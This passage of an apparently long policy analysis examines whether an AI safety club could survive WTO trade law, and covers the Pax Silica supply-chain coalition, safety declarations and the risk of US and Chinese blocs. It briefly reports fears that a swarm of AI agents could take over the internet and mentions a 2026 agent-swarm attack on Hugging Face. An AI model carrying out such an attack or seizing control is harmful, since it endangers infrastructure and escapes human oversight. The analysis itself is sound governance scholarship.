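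The second measure is a requirement on every model, wherever its developer trained it. Foreign and domestic developers would face the same tests, so the lax country would have little to complain about unless the details favoured local firms, such as by letting only domestic laboratories run the tests. A duty to notify the regulator before training is more open to challenge than a test of the finished model. The lax country could argue that two models that behave identically are "like products", however their developers trained them. In *EC–Seal Products*, the Appellate Body left open when a rule about how producers make something counts as a technical requirement. But the strict country would have a good defence, since some precautions are possible only before or during training.

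The third is Nordhaus's penalty, a tariff on everything from the lax country. As an invented example, suppose that country sells the strict one $50 billion of goods a year, of which $1 billion contain AI. A 4 per cent tariff would collect $2 billion, 98 per cent of it from goods without AI, such as shoes and furniture. The strict country would have to argue that taxing shoes protects people from dangerous models because the lax country's shoemakers will press their government to regulate AI. Economists might agree, but this link is much less direct than the one between shrimp nets and turtle deaths.

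| Measure | Rules at risk | Main weakness | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement on each model | Equal treatment of foreign firms; technical barriers | Duties that apply before training | Low |
| Ban by country, with entry for proven models | Equal treatment of members; ban on quotas | Proving that foreign regimes are not comparable | Medium |
| Ban by country, no exceptions | The same | Turns away careful developers | High |
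| Tariff on all goods | Equal treatment of members; agreed maximum tariffs | Hardly any of the goods involve AI | Very high |

The measures that put the most pressure on a lax government are generally the hardest to defend under WTO law. To comply, a club would have to give up much of the penalty on non-members that makes it a club.

### Two arguments that a club would be legal

Trager and colleagues conclude that their proposed trade bans would probably comply with WTO law. They base this on the exceptions for life, health and security, and on the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which favours requirements based on international standards. They suggest that the IAIO could write those standards.

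This last step works only if the organisation is open to everyone. In a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe tuna, the Appellate Body refused to treat a standard as international because countries could join the group that set it only by invitation. If a few major players founded the IAIO and chose whom to admit, its standards would have the same defect. The appendix also does not discuss careful developers in uncertified countries, and the plan's treatment of them may be its weakest point in court.

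In 2023 David Tarr and colleagues defended a much riskier measure, a tariff on all goods from non-members. They acknowledged that it would break both the rule on equal treatment and the agreed limits on tariffs. They rejected Nordhaus's solution, an amendment to WTO law, as too slow. Members must agree to an amendment by consensus, and then two-thirds of them must ratify it. This has happened only twice, and each time it took about twenty years. Tarr and colleagues recommended using the existing exceptions immediately.

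The 2026 version, *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, which Tarr wrote with the trade lawyer Petros Mavroidis, adapts the club to the case law. The tariff on non-members would be at most 10 per cent, and goods that help cut emissions would be exempt. Non-members' carbon-intensive goods would face higher tariffs. Because of *US–Shrimp*, each country could cut emissions however it liked. The paper relies partly on the exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, which a panel has accepted for measures against greenhouse gases. Mavroidis and Tarr admit that their club raises "unsettled questions of WTO law" but think a panel would uphold it.

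An AI club could not use the conservation argument, because public safety is not a natural resource. A conservation measure only has to relate to its aim, whereas a measure to protect life must be necessary. If Tarr's tariff would be a close case, the same tariff for AI safety would probably lose. An AI club could still borrow features from the case law, especially the freedom to choose methods and the rule that members must do at home what they demand of others.

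### Must a club let others qualify?

Under Article VII of the GATS, the WTO's agreement on services, a country may accept service suppliers' licences and certificates from some countries and not others. If it does so by agreement, it must give other interested WTO members an adequate opportunity to negotiate to join that agreement or make a similar one. If it recognises a country unilaterally, as the EU does with data protection, it must give other members a chance to show that their own requirements should be recognised too.

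An AI club with published criteria and a procedure for applicants would meet this duty under Article VII. A club as closed as the Diffusion Rule's group of 18 allies would breach it, though Article VII did not apply to that rule's limits on chips because chips are goods. If any member could veto an applicant, compliance would be less clear and would depend largely on whether the club gave safety-related reasons for refusing.

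Article VII of the GATS guarantees a country only an opportunity to seek recognition, so one with a weak regulator can still be refused. It refers to licences and requirements for suppliers, which fits licensing an AI firm better than approving a single model. The duty is looser for goods. Governments must consider accepting foreign technical rules that achieve the same aims, and must explain a refusal if asked, but they do not have to make recognition agreements.

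A country without evaluators would gain little from a right to prove that its regime is good enough. *US–Shrimp* helps such countries somewhat, because the United States lost partly for giving some suppliers more time and assistance than others. A club that trained one applicant's regulators for three years would find it hard to refuse similar help to another.

### Russia's complaint about the carbon border charge

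The closest test of these ideas is Russia's ongoing WTO challenge to the EU's CBAM. Russia asked for consultations in May 2025, calling CBAM a discriminatory measure "under the pretext of climate policy", according to S&P Global's *Russia targets EU carbon policies in WTO showdown* (2025). The EU refused to talk because of the war in Ukraine. It blocked Russia's first panel request in July 2026, and the WTO set up a panel on 25 September after a second request.

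*The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* (Garg, 2026) reports that Russia's claims against the CBAM cover equal treatment, the EU's agreed tariff limits and quantitative restrictions. Russia also argues that the EU's free emission allowances are an illegal export subsidy. *India joins Russia-EU CBAM dispute to protect exporers' interests* (Financial Express) reports that eighteen other WTO members, including China, India, Japan and the United States, have reserved the right to take part.

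The EU says it designed its carbon border charge to comply with WTO rules. Many scholars agree, though *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* criticises it for giving the poorest countries no special treatment. Importers can pay according to the actual emissions of the factory that made the goods, so the charge is more like a requirement on each AI model than a ban on models from certain countries. If the EU lost a WTO case on that point, even the legally safest design for AI would be in doubt. A loss over the free emission allowances it gives its own producers would matter less for AI, unless a country gave its own AI developers similar exemptions.

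Besides defending the charge, the EU said when it blocked the panel that it had suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its essential security interests (EEAS, *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, 2026). If the panel decides the case on security grounds, it may say little about whether a border charge can depend on how a foreign producer works.

### Duties on models that arrive as files

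Until this year, a country that wanted to charge customs duty on a downloaded model also faced a promise by WTO members, in place since 1998, not to put duties on electronic transmissions. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) notes that this covered software. The promise lapsed on 30 March 2026, when ministers meeting in Cameroon failed to renew it. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that the other 164 members had accepted. The WTO's General Council met in early October and left the matter unresolved, according to McLoone's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026).

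Most governments have not rushed to impose the duties they are now free to charge. The law firm Hogan Lovells expected little immediate effect, partly because collecting such duties takes time to arrange, and noted that the promise not to impose them had lapsed before, from 1999 to 2001. Many countries have also renounced these duties in other agreements. One of these, an e-commerce agreement, has 67 members, but the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan have questioned its status in the WTO, according to *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) on the Trade β Blog.

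The change matters little for AI safety, because the promise never prevented a country from banning an unsafe model, requiring tests or collecting sales tax on a foreign AI service. A country outside the other agreements could now charge duty on a downloaded model, but it would again need an exception if it charged more for models from countries with weaker AI rules.

### When the loser can appeal into the void

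All these rules depend on rulings that a losing country can now block by appealing. A panel's ruling binds the loser only after the WTO's members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocks the appointment of new judges, so an appealed case stops there. The United States blocked the steel rulings this way in January 2023.

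On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to fill the vacancies on the Appellate Body, and the United States rejected the proposal, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). US officials say the Appellate Body invented obligations that members had never agreed to, and have listed 56 examples. At the same meeting the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on new US duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent. A country can delay a panel in this way only once.

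Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the head of the WTO, calls it a "myth" that the system no longer works. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that members have brought 55 new cases despite the paralysis. Governments also still write laws with the WTO in mind, as the EU did with CBAM. But while the new cases show that governments find it useful to complain, perhaps as a way to start negotiations, they don't show that the losers comply.

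Even when appeals worked, the WTO was a weak restraint on fast-moving policy. A losing country has to change its measure but owes nothing for past harm. If it refuses, the winner may restrict the loser's trade in return, up to the value of the damage, but this is of little use to a small country. In the gambling case, Antigua asked to retaliate against the United States by $3.4 billion a year, and an arbitrator allowed it $21 million. Disputes are also slow, and Russia waited 16 months just for a panel.

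Governments that lose a case and want to comply can also get stuck. After panels found fault with EU rules on palm oil fuels, the European Commission adopted amendments in April 2026, but the European Parliament objected to them in July.

Members of the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which include the EU, China and Brazil, agree to take appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators and accept the result. In 2021 the EU also gave itself the power to retaliate against countries that delay a dispute by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases.

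The law therefore restrains some potential founders of an AI club more than others. If the United States and the EU adopted the same ban on Chinese AI models and China challenged both, China could obtain a binding ruling against the EU. The United States could appeal a panel ruling against it and keep its ban, facing only whatever retaliation China chose to risk.

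## Pax Silica: the AI supply-chain club that exists

Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, grew from seven members to about 25 in eight months, which is some evidence of how readily governments join a club built around AI. It requires little of its members and formally denies very little to non-members. It therefore avoids most of the trouble at the WTO, where a club that penalised countries for lax AI rules would face years of argument.

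### Who has joined

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UK sign the founding declaration |
| January 2026 | Qatar and the United Arab Emirates join |
| February 2026 | India joins during an AI summit in New Delhi |
| 25 June 2026 | Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, the EU and others join at a summit in Washington |
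| 15 November 2026 | Ten members sign the San Francisco Declaration |

The Hudson Institute (2026), a US think tank, lists Qatar and the Emirates as the eighth and ninth signatories. The Emirates and the Netherlands attended the launch without signing, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *США створюють коаліцію Pax Silica для ізоляції Китаю щодо АІ-технологій*, a Ukrainian report. The Emirates signed about a month later and the Netherlands half a year later.

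Nine new parties signed around the June summit, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), or ten, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), a Swedish report based on the Financial Times, names the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands. The European Commission signed for the EU, citing supply-chain security and new business for European firms, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

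ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. In June, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI, and some outlets wrongly give that number as Pax Silica's membership.

Bean summarises critics who call the coalition non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and who find it odd that Canada and Mexico are missing. But the membership covers the chip industry well. If Taiwan is included, its members are home to Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the three companies that dominate high-bandwidth memory. These are the countries that O'Keefe or Belfield would need for a chip club.

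### What members promise and receive

The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, sets out the signatories' intentions in about a page and a half. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies", screen investments more carefully and act together against dumping and overcapacity. They will cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology and "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology, from minerals to frontier models. The text has no deadlines, penalties, or procedure for admitting or expelling members.

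Pax Silica makes countries a very different offer from the Diffusion Rule, which ranked them. The Carnegie Endowment called it a "volte-face" in March 2026 and noted that the US government had not yet attached any licensing requirement to it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, the coalition seems to choose members for their capabilities, and the Trump administration cares less than its predecessor did about restricting access to frontier AI and more about making deals. At least three members have committed funding to the project.

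The benefits are modest so far. In June Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the initiative, announced Pax Pass, a project for members that ship high-value AI supply-chain goods through Panama, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Presumably it would make those shipments quicker or simpler. Pax Pass is the coalition's nearest thing to a club good, but a country could do without it fairly comfortably.

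The Philippines expects investment and influence. A planned 1,620-hectare manufacturing hub north of Manila would process nickel and other minerals into materials for chips. In Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026), President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. calls the coalition his country's "best opportunity to be part of the global discussion on AI". He also told protesters, who fear for the land of the Indigenous Aeta people, that "there is no deal yet". The hub needs a law from the Philippine Congress, according to Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica hub to go through Congress* (2026). So joining was easy, and domestic politics became difficult only when the government had to find a site.

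Membership does not guarantee access to American technology. Singapore, a founder, signed the San Francisco Declaration in the same week that the Commerce Department put it on the list of countries that need licences for advanced chips. US rules determine who gets chips, and the department released its latest one within a day of the signing (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The founding declaration also gave members no right to keep using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models when US export controls led the company to withdraw them in 2026.

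### The San Francisco Declaration

The signatories will jointly protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, according to the State Department's text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Sensitive technology means goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage or economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power supplies and data networks. The signatories call protecting them "a shared endeavor" but do not commit to any particular export control or security standard.

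They did agree to set up working groups. The five proposed groups would cover pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. Governments at the meeting discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), so results are unlikely before spring 2027.

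The signatories were the seven founders plus Qatar, the Emirates and India. They make up well under half of the membership, but they signed at a "founders retreat", so the low number is weak evidence of the other members' views. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). No public confirmation had followed by early December.

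The US government has said Pax Silica does not aim to isolate any country, but China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive" groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

### No safety condition

Neither declaration requires members to regulate frontier models or developers to test them. The founding text comes closest in a line recognising that "trustworthy systems" are essential to security and prosperity. The San Francisco text counts technologies whose "misuse" could pose significant risks to members as sensitive. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could fit that description, but members would respond by guarding the model from outsiders, and its developer would still be free to release it.

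The working group on security and resilience could in principle take up safety testing, but the discussions around the November meeting suggest a different emphasis. The Emirati delegate talked with the president of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, about securing models, and with The Boring Company, which digs tunnels, about protecting infrastructure from attack.

The separate statement that 35 governments signed in June, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, leans away from safety rules. Its signatories say they want an approach to AI "that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation". MLex summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. According to MENA Startup Digest's *UAE, Qatar, and Bahrain Sign Key US-Led Pact*, the signatories also agreed to explore joint exports of AI technology and to expand access to computing power. At the summit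 Helberg said that "innovation, entrepreneurship, investment and technological leadership" were the surest path to prosperity.

The statement isn't binding either. But a minister who opposed a licensing law could now cite it, and a government that wanted to please Washington would have a reason to listen. The coalition may therefore make it slightly harder politically to adopt the rules that a safety club would require.

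The Emirates suggested a platform that would show where advanced US chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The platform is meant to reassure the United States that chips aren't reaching China. If members built it, its records would also help a safety regulator find large training runs, so it could later serve a safety club. The offer came from a country that wants to buy chips, although such countries might be expected to resist tracking.

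### What a safety condition would change

The participation condition requires *C* − *B* to be less than *P*, the loss from staying outside. In Pax Silica *C* is close to zero, so a signature shows only that a government thinks *P* is at least slightly above zero. Even 25 signatures don't establish whether *P* is $500 million a year for a typical member or $50 billion.

The table applies the condition to the middle power from the earlier examples, which has a net cost of $5 billion a year and would lose $6 billion from a chip ban. All the figures are invented. Signing Pax Silica costs the country $0.1 billion in officials' time and friction with China, and membership brings it $0.5 billion in investment and smoother trade.

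| Version of Pax Silica | *C* − *B* | *P* | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it is | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |
| With a safety condition | $5.1 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| With a safety condition, and chips only for members | $5.1 billion | $6.5 billion | Yes |

If the coalition added a safety condition and changed nothing else, this country would leave. To keep it, the members would have to ban chip sales to outsiders, and chip companies would lose revenue. The country would also have to trust the United States to keep the ban in place, which is harder after the Diffusion Rule.

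The founding declaration promised cooperation in protecting sensitive technology, but that didn't secure Dutch support when Washington asked for something expensive. The Netherlands signed the declaration in June, and by December it was strongly opposing the MATCH Act's limits on ASML's sales to China, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). France opposed them too. The Dutch case is only one example, and export controls directly hurt a very large Dutch company, whereas a safety condition would do much less harm to a country without frontier developers.

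Even as a member, Europe isn't convinced that its access is secure either. On 3 December, Ursula von der Leyen, whose Commission had signed in June, said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). She was speaking at a conference where eight European companies, including ASML and Mistral, pledged to develop the continent's own AI and computing capacity. If members expect to lose access whether or not they belong, *P* shrinks, and the club can ask for less in return.

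### A declaration with safety in it

On 9 November 2026, six days before the San Francisco meeting, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris that does contain safety commitments. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026) commits signatories to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share information about serious incidents. Developers commit to having a way to shut down their models, including during training. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

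Nine governments signed the Paris text, two more than Pax Silica had on its first day, so mentioning safety does not by itself deter governments from signing. But the text has no penalty and reserves nothing for its signatories, so it tests the incentives of a safety club no better than Pax Silica does. Each country also has a way out of the commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", because national authorities establish or recognise those standards, and developers have little to comply with where the authorities have established none.

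The US government is not among the signatories, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are. Only Japan and the UK signed in both Paris and San Francisco. Bahrain was able to sign both the Paris text and the June statement on AI opportunity because they are vague enough not to conflict. A licensing law backed by a trade ban would force such governments to choose.

### The standards proposal at Evian

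G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of several AI companies on 17 June 2026, during their summit at Evian in France. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with "the international democratic community". Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Sam Altman of OpenAI told them not to cede their responsibilities to AI labs like his. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) gives this account of the meeting. The Paris signatories later listed the Evian meeting among the efforts they were building on.

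The companies have a commercial interest in common standards, because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than several. Brookings accepts this and thinks governments should take up the offer with two changes. Governments and civil society would help write the standards, and compliance would be compulsory, since a voluntary standard is "only a suggestion". Brookings cites two precedents. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, and countries that ignored its standards risked blacklisting. The Basel Committee wrote new capital rules for banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and national regulators enforced them.

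Brookings credits the G7 with creating the Basel Committee after the crisis, but central bankers founded it in 1974. The standards Brookings has in mind also deal mostly with competition, such as whether app developers can connect to a model and get enough computing power. This is a bigger weakness, because a company could meet all of them and still release a dangerous model.

The two precedents would also affect regulatory arbitrage differently. Under the Basel approach, each government enforces the standard on its own firms, so a developer could still escape by training in a country that had not adopted it. The Task Force puts pressure on such countries directly. An AI standard enforced that way would need something that members could withhold from outsiders, and the obvious candidate is advanced chips, whose supply Pax Silica's members control.

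They would rely on the United States both to lead the standards body and to accept its verdicts on American developers. In February, at the same New Delhi summit where India joined Pax Silica, US delegation head Michael Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*.

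## Would a safety club deepen the split between US-led and China-led blocs?

The United States has most of the world's compute, and China has the second-largest share. A safety club of the United States and its allies would leave China out. If outsiders then joined one after another, as they joined the Montreal Protocol, a careless developer would eventually have no country with looser rules to move to. If China set up its own club instead, developers could choose between two sets of rules, and each side might loosen its rules to attract business from the other.

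### The case for starting with allies

The fullest recent argument for starting with allies is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At home, he wants independent testers to examine every model above a compute threshold for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Abroad, a coalition of democracies would coordinate these rules. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries, defend one another against hostile AI, and reject AI-powered repression.

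The coalition would begin with democracies because they would join most readily, and would later admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei wants membership to become steadily more attractive and exclusion more damaging, which would raise *P* in the participation condition. He considers this urgent because he expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines in World War II.

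He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but if it doesn't, he wants the coalition to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives negotiation more room. Companies would first admit outside evaluators, then companies in democracies would coordinate safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

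Tim Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer US lead over China would allow more time to manage the risks and give American negotiators more leverage. The lead provides leverage only if the negotiators are prepared to trade some of it away, since a chip ban that stays in place whatever China does gives Beijing nothing to bargain for. In KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's compute.

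The condition on repression causes a similar problem. China would fail it however carefully its developers tested their models, so it could not join the coalition by meeting the safety rules. A club that required only safety rules could in principle admit China. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, though Amodei's testing law would restrict Anthropic too.

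### Dangers on both sides of the boundary

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Peace Institute, 2026), Jordan Ryan welcomes Amodei's testing law but criticises the coalition. A pathogen designed with the help of a frontier model would infect people in member and non-member countries alike. Inspectors need access wherever dangerous work is done, including in rival countries, and governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Developing countries are among the most exposed because their health systems and cyber defences are weak, but they appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits. Ryan would start a UN General Assembly process on verification and have a body broader than any one coalition certify the most dangerous systems.

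Amodei would let most countries join the coalition if they met its standards, so Ryan goes too far in describing it as a closed group. Ryan's point about pathogens is harder to answer.

The best reply is that a UN process might be too slow. Ryan himself recalls that negotiators spent a decade on inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States walked away in 2001. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, and a UN process might not finish in time even if he is wrong by several years.

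Much of the danger also comes from inside the proposed coalition. The incident that alarmed Amodei, a July 2026 attack by a swarm of agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, began at OpenAI, a US company. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so a strict American law would probably reduce the risk more than a treaty that Washington ignored. Such a law might also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

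Ryan's side could answer that this is an argument for regulating at home, which the United States could do without denying anyone chips. Members' tests would also do little about a Chinese open-weight model that their citizens can download.

Nuclear history doesn't clearly favour either side of this debate. Ryan points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections served rivals as well as friends. But the United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of the treaty between themselves, and China and France stayed outside until 1992. The Soviet Union also took part when the main suppliers began coordinating nuclear exports in 1975. The precedent suggests that the strongest rivals have to agree early, which neither a club of democracies nor a General Assembly process would guarantee.

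An agreement that included China would also have drawbacks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that its plan would give up the US lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and burden industry and financial markets, but it thinks racing would be worse.

Other critics think a coalition would itself add to the danger. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a Current Affairs essay responding to an earlier essay in which Amodei called his alliance an "entente", raises the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which responds in kind. A safety club could lead Chinese officials to see safety rules as a pretext and reject even those that would protect China. Lorenzo Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the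 West out of AI cooperation*, suggests appealing to shared vulnerability instead, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their arms talks.

### What China offers

China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. In the plan, China promised developing countries help with infrastructure and training, supported open-source AI, and gave the United Nations a central role. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, and President Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at that autumn's Asia-Pacific summit. They said the organisation would spread technology and coordinate rules, and announced no penalty for countries with weak safety laws. In September 2026 KNBA described Xi as calling for a global governance framework among the Global South.

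China's open models may matter more than its institutions. They are often cheaper to use than American ones, and a country can adapt them without signing anything. About 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, which are adapted from existing models, now build on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. These models lower *P* for a US-led club, because a state that loses access to American models can still use good Chinese ones. *P* falls much less for chips, since Huawei makes so few.

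Beijing reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". After ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive" groupings.

Some researchers who would have to carry out a safety agreement are hostile too. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a popular post by Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek. Liu wants everyone to have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Online comments were overwhelmingly supportive, though they may not represent Chinese researchers in general.

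China does not necessarily dismiss the risks. Chen Yixin, the head of its Ministry of State Security, warned in September that foreign models could find weaknesses in Chinese infrastructure on a large scale. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, a research firm, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. The US government similarly overlooks the risks of American progress. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaks of "dangerous" Chinese models, but the US has no licensing law for American ones.

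### Dominoes or a second club

The economist Richard Baldwin's 1993 domino theory explains how a trade bloc can keep growing. When a bloc forms or deepens, exporters in other countries lose sales to rivals inside it and press their governments to join. Each new member enlarges the market that the remaining outsiders can't reach on equal terms, so governments that once refused change their minds. Sweden, Finland and Austria applied to join the European Community after it began building its single market.

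The opposite had happened earlier in Europe, where six countries founded the European Economic Community in 1957 and Britain and six others responded with the European Free Trade Association in 1960. But Britain applied to join the larger bloc a year later, so a second club may not last if its members have more to gain from the first.

In the table's invented example, a US-led club bans AI trade with outsiders, and its rules cost each new member a net $1 billion a year. Countries X, Y and Z each trade $2 billion a year in AI with one another, and they decide in that order whether to join.

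| Country ($ billion a year) | AI trade with founders | AI trade with China | Result if it joins | Result if it stays out | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, first | 8 | 2 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 2 + 4 = 6 | Yes |
| Y, after X | 6 | 4 | 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Yes |
| Z, after X and Y | 3 | 7 | 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 | 7 | No |

If Y had decided before X, it would have stayed out, because it would have had $8 billion outside the club and $5 billion inside. Once X joins, Y gets $6 billion outside and $7 billion inside, so it joins too. Z does too much business with China to join even after X and Y. If China offered Y cheap models and data centres worth another $2 billion for staying out, Y would get $8 billion outside and $7 billion inside, and X would be the last to join. China could then build a club around Y and Z.

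Whether a safety club would deepen the split depends on how much outsiders trade with each side, whether they can qualify, whether they expect the penalty to last, and whether China can replace what the club withholds.

| Condition | Position in 2026 | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| China can't replace what the club withholds | True of chips for now, much less true of models | Dominoes for chips, a second club for models |
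| Outsiders trade mainly with the founders | Varies widely; many developing countries depend on China | Dominoes in some regions, a second club in others |
| Any country can qualify | Pax Silica has no published procedure, and Amodei's coalition excludes repressive states | A second club |
| The penalty will last | The US dropped the Diffusion Rule and now sells H200s to China | Waiting |

The second condition makes a worldwide domino effect unlikely. Michael McFaul argues in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that developing countries that rely on Chinese goods and investment won't accept a division into two economic blocs, especially if Chinese firms offer cheaper AI models and Washington offers no alternative.

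The controls that exploit the chip advantage may also shrink it. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it builds its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. President Trump said in November that if the United States won't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". A ban might bring other countries into the club quickly but also give China a stronger reason to become the alternative supplier.

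Pax Silica has grown from seven members to about 25, a pattern that resembles Baldwin's domino effect but lacks its mechanism. Outsiders lose very little by staying out, so their exporters have hardly any reason to lobby for entry.

### States with ties to both sides

The United Arab Emirates has given up the most for American technology. It joined the BRICS group, which includes China and Russia, in 2024, but its leading AI company, G42, agreed to phase out Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested in it that year. The government signed the Pax Silica declaration in January 2026 and later suggested a platform to track advanced US chips. G42 also has a safety framework that tightens scrutiny as models become more capable, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026). This is some evidence that access to chips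 can change a state's behaviour, though G42 gave up Chinese equipment rather than lax rules.

Singapore helped found Pax Silica, but in 2025 its national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. A ban on AI from uncertified countries would make Singapore choose between its own model and the club, unless the club admitted individual models that passed its tests. Membership of Pax Silica also didn't exempt Singapore from the new US chip licences in November.

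India has kept more distance from China. It banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, and it signed both Pax Silica declarations. But it belongs to BRICS, whose leaders called in 2025 for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance.

Brazil is the least attached of the four to Washington. It is another BRICS member and is fighting US duties at the WTO. In 2025 TikTok announced plans for a large data centre in the state of Ceará, and a year later the United States put Brazil on the list of countries that need licences for advanced chips. Brazil also has an adequacy decision from the EU, which gives it a partner outside both camps.

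Europe is trying to depend less on either side while remaining in Pax Silica. At the December conference in Paris, Mistral and ASML said they would develop computing capacity, and BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML committed to large chip design centres. The French presidency, which sponsors the plan, says the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP by 2030 to 2035, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Another 80 companies presented projects worth just over €3 billion, and the European Commission is preparing a fund for technology companies. The EU has too little compute to replace American supplies soon. If it becomes less dependent later, exclusion from a US-led club would hurt it less.

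These states have mostly taken what each side offers because neither side yet makes them choose. A safety club with a strict trade ban would make them choose, so it would probably have fewer members than Pax Silica at first.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, both presidents affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

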